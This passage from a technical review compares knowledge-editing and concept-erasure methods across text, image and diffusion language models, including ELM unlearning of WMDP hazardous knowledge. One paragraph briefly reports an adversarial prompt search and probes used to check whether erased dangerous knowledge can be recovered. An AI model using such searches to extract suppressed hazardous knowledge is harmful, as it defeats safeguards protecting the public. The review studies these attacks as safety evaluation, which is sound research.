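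Bau's group instead found a single internal variable that controlled the brightness of the lamps in a GAN trained on pictures of bedrooms. Turning it down switched the lamps off and left the rest of the room lit, but light reflected on the wall stayed in place. If a room had two lamps, the variable dimmed both together. About 20 other variables controlled subtler lighting effects.

TIME couldn't make this change if no prompt produces unlit lamps, because it copies its target from a destination prompt that already works. Finding a variable inside the model doesn't require such a prompt. But the example compares prompting one model with intervening in another, a GAN that takes no text. A fairer comparison would test prompts, an internal change and fine-tuning on the same text-to-image model. Also, setting a variable during generation is steering rather than model editing.

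### ESD's idea in a language model

ESD's derivation starts from probabilities that an image diffusion model can't compute directly but a language model can, at least for one token at a time. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) used this ability to adapt ESD's idea to text, in a method they call Erasure of Language Memory (ELM).

ESD makes an image less likely the better the unwanted concept describes it. ELM uses two descriptions of a text X. One, c₋, presents the text as the work of an expert in the unwanted subject, and the other, c₊, as the work of a novice. ELM aims for

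P_new(X) ∝ P(X) × [P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X)]^η

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals P(X | c₊)/P(X | c₋) up to a constant. The model can supply both of these probabilities if one puts the novice or expert description in front of the text. ELM applies the ratio to each possible next token x:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) × [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

Suppose only two tokens can come next, a correct technical term and a vague word. The model gives the term a probability of 0.6 without a description, 0.8 with the expert description and 0.3 with the novice one. With η = 1, the term's new weight is 0.6 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.225, and the vague word's is 0.4 × 0.7/0.2 = 1.4. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the term's probability is about 0.14.

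Taking logarithms shows that ELM's target resembles ESD's. ELM adds η times the novice prediction minus the expert prediction to the ordinary prediction, whereas ESD adds η times the prediction without the concept's name minus the prediction with it. ELM therefore specifies what the model should predict more as well as what it should predict less, like the versions of ESD's target that use a substitute concept.

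ELM trains low-rank additions to the early layers to match this target on texts about the unwanted subject. It adds two losses that ESD lacks. One keeps predictions on other texts close to the original model's. The other, used for smaller models, trains them to keep writing fluently after a prompt about the erased subject.

The main tests use WMDP's questions about biology and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. MMLU tests general knowledge. The researchers measured the fluency of the edited model's text by how well a second language model could predict it, with lower scores for more predictable text. RMU is the unlearning method published with WMDP.

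| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Surprise at the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Unedited | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Unedited | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
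| Qwen2.5-32B | Unedited | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |

On Zephyr, ELM and RMU erase about equally well, but ELM leaves the model more fluent. On Llama 3 Instruct, ELM erases far more than RMU, but the edited model writes less predictable text. Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy on Harry Potter questions fell from 66.4% to 38.3% with ELM, 51.0% with RMU, and 58.6% with WhoIsHarryPotter, a method designed to erase Harry Potter knowledge.

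Gandikota and colleagues tested whether the target borrowed from ESD causes the drop in accuracy by replacing it with a random target in Zephyr. Biology accuracy was still 57.9%, so the target matters a great deal for biology. But cybersecurity accuracy fell to 28.7%, almost as low as with the real target. Removing the loss that protects other texts lowered MMLU accuracy to 23.6%, no better than guessing.

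ELM also did well in two tests for hidden knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the edited Zephyr's internal vectors did little better than chance at the WMDP questions. An automated search ran for 5,000 steps without finding a prompt ending that would make the model answer a dangerous question. Inputs found by search had been much more successful against ESD in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the searches and the edits are too different to conclude that the idea works better in text. ELM's developers ran all these tests themselves, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence, especially one that tries to train the knowledge back in.

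### Editing a model that both writes and draws

ELM and ESD change different models, so a more direct way to compare text and images is to make one edit in a model that produces both. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called UniKE and three such models, Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2. In each, a language model reads the prompt and passes vectors to a diffusion transformer, which generates the image.

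UniKE has 2,971 subjects to edit. For 964 of them, the edit changes a visible attribute, such as making apples blue. For the other 2,007, it changes a relation, such as a person's occupation or a building's location. The researchers edited the language model with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, a variant of MEMIT, making the edits one after another in the same model.

Text efficacy is the share of edits after which the model's most likely next token is the first token of the new answer. For example, "blue" should follow "The color of the apple is". For the image test, the model generates an image from a prompt that mentions neither the old colour nor the new one. A large vision-language model then judges whether the image shows a blue apple.

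The two headline figures, a text efficacy of about 92% and a best image accuracy of 18.5%, come from different models and editors. The 92% is for OmniGen2 with AlphaEdit and covers only relation edits. For each model, the table gives the overall scores of the editor that did best in the direct image test. The last column shows results when the edited model first wrote out the information it had stored about the subject, which became part of the image prompt.

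| Model and editor | Text efficacy | Image accuracy | Image accuracy after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1, PMET | 72.2 | 9.7 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B, PMET | 76.3 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2, AlphaEdit | 76.4 | 11.5 | 17.9 |

The gap is still large when both scores come from the same model and editor. Writing first raised overall image accuracy for every model-editor pair. The largest gain was 18.6 percentage points, for Ovis-U1 with PMET, while BLIP3o gained much less.

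### How much of the gap is due to images?

The text test uses the same sentence as the edit, whereas the image test uses a new one, so some of the gap may come from the change of wording. UniKE provides evidence of this. It also tests attributes in harder settings, such as a peacock in its natural habitat or a scarf inspired by a peacock. Moving from the direct question to a realistic setting reduced text efficacy by roughly 70%, with no images involved. The overall scores in the table exclude these settings and match an average over the 959 direct attribute prompts and the 2,007 relations, so they describe the easiest version of the image test.

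Gao and colleagues don't report image accuracy for the unedited models. They include an example of one unedited model's output, but a single example can't show how often an image matches the new fact by chance. In TIMED, which uses CLIP to check images, about one in ten images from the unedited model passed. UniKE's check is stricter, so its baseline may be lower, but even a low baseline would matter when image scores are between 7% and 19%.

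There is also no score for prompts that state the new fact. If a model can't draw a cube-shaped watermelon when asked to, its failure to draw one after an edit is little evidence that the edit itself failed. Shape was the hardest attribute to change. Among relations, the creator was one of the hardest to change, presumably because a picture of a thing seldom shows who made it.

The tests in which the model writes before it draws partly make up for the missing control. In BLIP3o edited with AlphaEdit, the written text contained the new answer in 61.7% of cases, but only 17.3% of the pictures passed. Having the fact in the prompt was therefore usually not enough, so the drawing or the judging must cause much of that model's gap between text and pictures. The gap was smaller in Ovis-U1 edited with PMET, where 53.6% of the texts and 28.3% of the pictures contained the new answer.

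### A weak signal to the image generator

Gao and colleagues propose that the edit's effect does not carry through to the image generator. An edit only has to make one token more likely than the others to change a text answer, but to change a picture it has to alter the vectors that the diffusion transformer receives in a direction that the transformer responds to.

In Ovis-U1, a fixed matrix compresses each vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,536 before the transformer receives it. This step kept only 32% to 35% of the edit's squared size, close to the 37.5% it would keep on average for a change in a random direction.

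They also measured how far an edit turned the average vector at the transformer's input, on a scale where 0 means no change in direction. For PMET, the shift was 0.018 in both Ovis-U1 and OmniGen2, and 0.031 in BLIP3o. When the model wrote the fact down first, the shift grew to 0.154 in Ovis-U1, 0.092 in OmniGen2 and 0.064 in BLIP3o. Ovis-U1 had the largest increase and also gained the most in image accuracy.

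These measurements support the idea of a weak signal, but compression can't be the whole explanation, because OmniGen2 has no such matrix and still had the same direct shift as Ovis-U1. The comparison also covers only three models, which differ in many other ways. Measuring the shift between "an apple" and "a blue apple" in the unedited model would show how large a change the transformer needs.

The editors' targets may explain more. MEMIT and related methods search for a value that produces the right next token, without measuring the effect on the picture. ReFACT and EMCID, which change pictures in Stable Diffusion, use targets based on the prompt's vectors or the noise prediction. A natural next experiment would be to edit Ovis-U1 or OmniGen2 with a target defined on the vectors that the image generator receives.

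UniKE also can't show whether an edit that fails to transfer does so because images differ from text or because a diffusion process uses the edited model differently. All three models generate text one token at a time but generate images by denoising.

### The same facts in two kinds of language model

Diffusion models of text help separate these explanations. A masked diffusion language model starts with every position of its answer hidden. At each step it predicts all the hidden tokens, reveals some of them, and uses those to improve its next predictions. It can use the text on both sides of a position to predict the token there, whereas a GPT-style model uses only the text before it.

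*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares matched pairs of models. LLaDA is paired with Llama 3 8B, which has the same number of layers and about as many parameters. Dream 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are more closely matched, because Dream's training started from Qwen's weights. The task, facts and editing method were the same within each pair, so this comparison comes much closer than UniKE to isolating the effect of how the model generates its answer.

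In both kinds of model, causal tracing showed an effect in early to middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models recalled with similar confidence. To choose where to edit, Park and Jo tried different tokens and layers with an adapted version of MEMIT rather than relying on tracing. The best edits were again at the last subject token in early to middle layers.

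The two kinds of model differed on longer answers. About 98% of the new answers in CounterFact are a single token in LLaDA's tokenizer. Park and Jo therefore built a second test from another dataset, with 200 facts for each answer length. The table gives efficacy in percent.

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
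| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

Suppose an edit changes Lionel Messi's club from Barcelona to Inter Miami. The adapted MEMIT searches for a value that makes the model predict both "Inter" and "Miami" while both are hidden. During generation, the model may reveal "Miami" first and then predict "Inter" with "Miami" visible, a case the search did not include.

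To test this explanation, Park and Jo selected edits after which LLaDA predicted every token correctly while the whole answer was hidden. They then revealed one correct token. In 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the length of the answer, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong. Since the revealed token was correct, an earlier mistake can't have caused these failures.

Their correction includes partly revealed answers in the search for the new value, choosing the number and positions of the revealed tokens at random. It worked whatever order the model used to reveal its tokens. On four-token answers in LLaDA, it raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 34% to 91%, but PMET's only from 57% to 67%. Paraphrases remained harder, and with the corrected MEMIT, LLaDA gave the new four-token answer to only 36% of them.

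In image editing, ESD already applies a partial version of this correction by training on partly denoised images. Closed-form edits to a U-Net's cross-attention need it less, because their inputs are the same at every denoising step. In a diffusion transformer such as FLUX, those inputs change, so an edit fitted only to the first step might fail at later ones. Park and Jo's result is a good reason to test for this failure, but it doesn't show that the failure happens.

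### Tracing across the denoising steps

In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about where masked diffusion models store facts. They restored an internal state at one denoising step and measured how much the right answer recovered at later steps. In LLaDA-8B-Base, the strongest effects came from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, in layers 8 to 19 and early in an eight-step generation.

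This conflicts with Park and Jo less than it seems to. Restoring the residual stream restores everything the earlier layers have contributed, so it should have a larger effect than restoring a single feed-forward layer. The map also averages over only eight facts, all about the invented authors in TOFU.

The method built on this tracing is also steering rather than model editing, because it does not change the model's weights. It stores a key for each fact and a direction that leads from the old answer towards a replacement such as "I don't know." At every denoising step, it compares the model's current vectors with the stored keys and adds the matching directions. It sets the strength of each direction by solving the same kind of penalised least-squares problem as TIME's edit.

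In the main result, the log-probability of 40 facts to forget fell by 83 nats, where a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. The table shows what happened to facts the model should have kept.

| Method | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | −35.7 | −34.8 |
| TimeROME-DLM, strength 0.5 | −37.6 | −36.3 |
| TimeROME-DLM, strength 1 | −42.0 | −40.3 |
| TimeROME-DLM, strength 2 | −118.9 | −89.1 |
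| AlphaEdit | −47.6 | −39.8 |

At strength 2, the facts to keep lost 54 nats. At the gentler settings, the facts to keep and the facts to forget fell by nearly the same amount, so the method hardly distinguished between them. AlphaEdit affected the facts to forget less than the strongest setting did, but it was more selective than any of the three settings. Yao and colleagues also report a forget-quality score, where higher is better. Their strongest setting scored lowest of all the methods (0.15, compared with 0.51 without an edit), a result they present as a success.

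They argue that editors designed for ordinary language models don't transfer to masked diffusion models, and their version of MEMIT lowered the log-probability of the facts it was meant to remove by only about 3 nats. Park and Jo's version successfully inserted single-token answers. Park and Jo replaced facts rather than removing them, but their results still show that such editors can transfer.

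### How the wording gets into the key

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, offered an explanation for why edits to these models often fail on paraphrases. In a GPT-style model, the vectors for "Lionel Messi" in "Lionel Messi plays for" can't contain information from "plays for", because those words come later. In a masked diffusion model they can, so the key that the feed-forward layers receive depends on the wording of the question as well as on the person.

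Guo and colleagues call this combined vector a factual access state. To locate it in LLaDA-8B, they hid the subject with mask tokens, which the model was trained on, and then restored parts of the network. Restoring the first attention layer alone recovered 24% of the lost probability, restoring the next eight feed-forward layers recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the words for the relation, the first attention layer kept 84% of its effect. This layer therefore mainly brings the relation's wording into the subject's vector.

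Guo and colleagues' results may also help explain why tracing pointed to different layers in CLIP and GPT. When they tested LLaDA one layer at a time, only the first attention layer stood out, and no feed-forward layer in the two regions they examined had an effect above about 3%. When they restored ten adjacent layers together, feed-forward layers dominated. The LLaDA results therefore match those for CLIP when layers are tested singly, as they were in CLIP, and those for GPT when layers are grouped, as is common for GPT-style models. This supports the suspicion that the difference between CLIP and GPT comes partly from the procedures. Tracing CLIP with groups of layers would test this directly.

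The explanation suggests that an edit should fit the new value to many versions of a question. Guo and colleagues' Multi-View Edit starts from one statement of the new fact and hides different parts of it. Some versions hide the answer, some also hide part of the relation, and others add surrounding text. Reverse versions show the new answer and hide the subject. The method finds one value for the forward versions and another for the reverse ones, then writes both into the early feed-forward layers.

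The edit with partly hidden relations worked on at least 97.6% of the original prompts in two benchmarks and did better on paraphrases than a matched edit without them. Little else differed between the two edits, so the comparison is good evidence that variation in wording matters. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream, whereas published editing methods for ordinary language models gained less than three percentage points.

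Unlike the ordinary editors, Multi-View Edit trains on the reverse direction, which makes its gain on reverse questions less surprising. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary language model a separate edit for each direction and then ask it the same questions.
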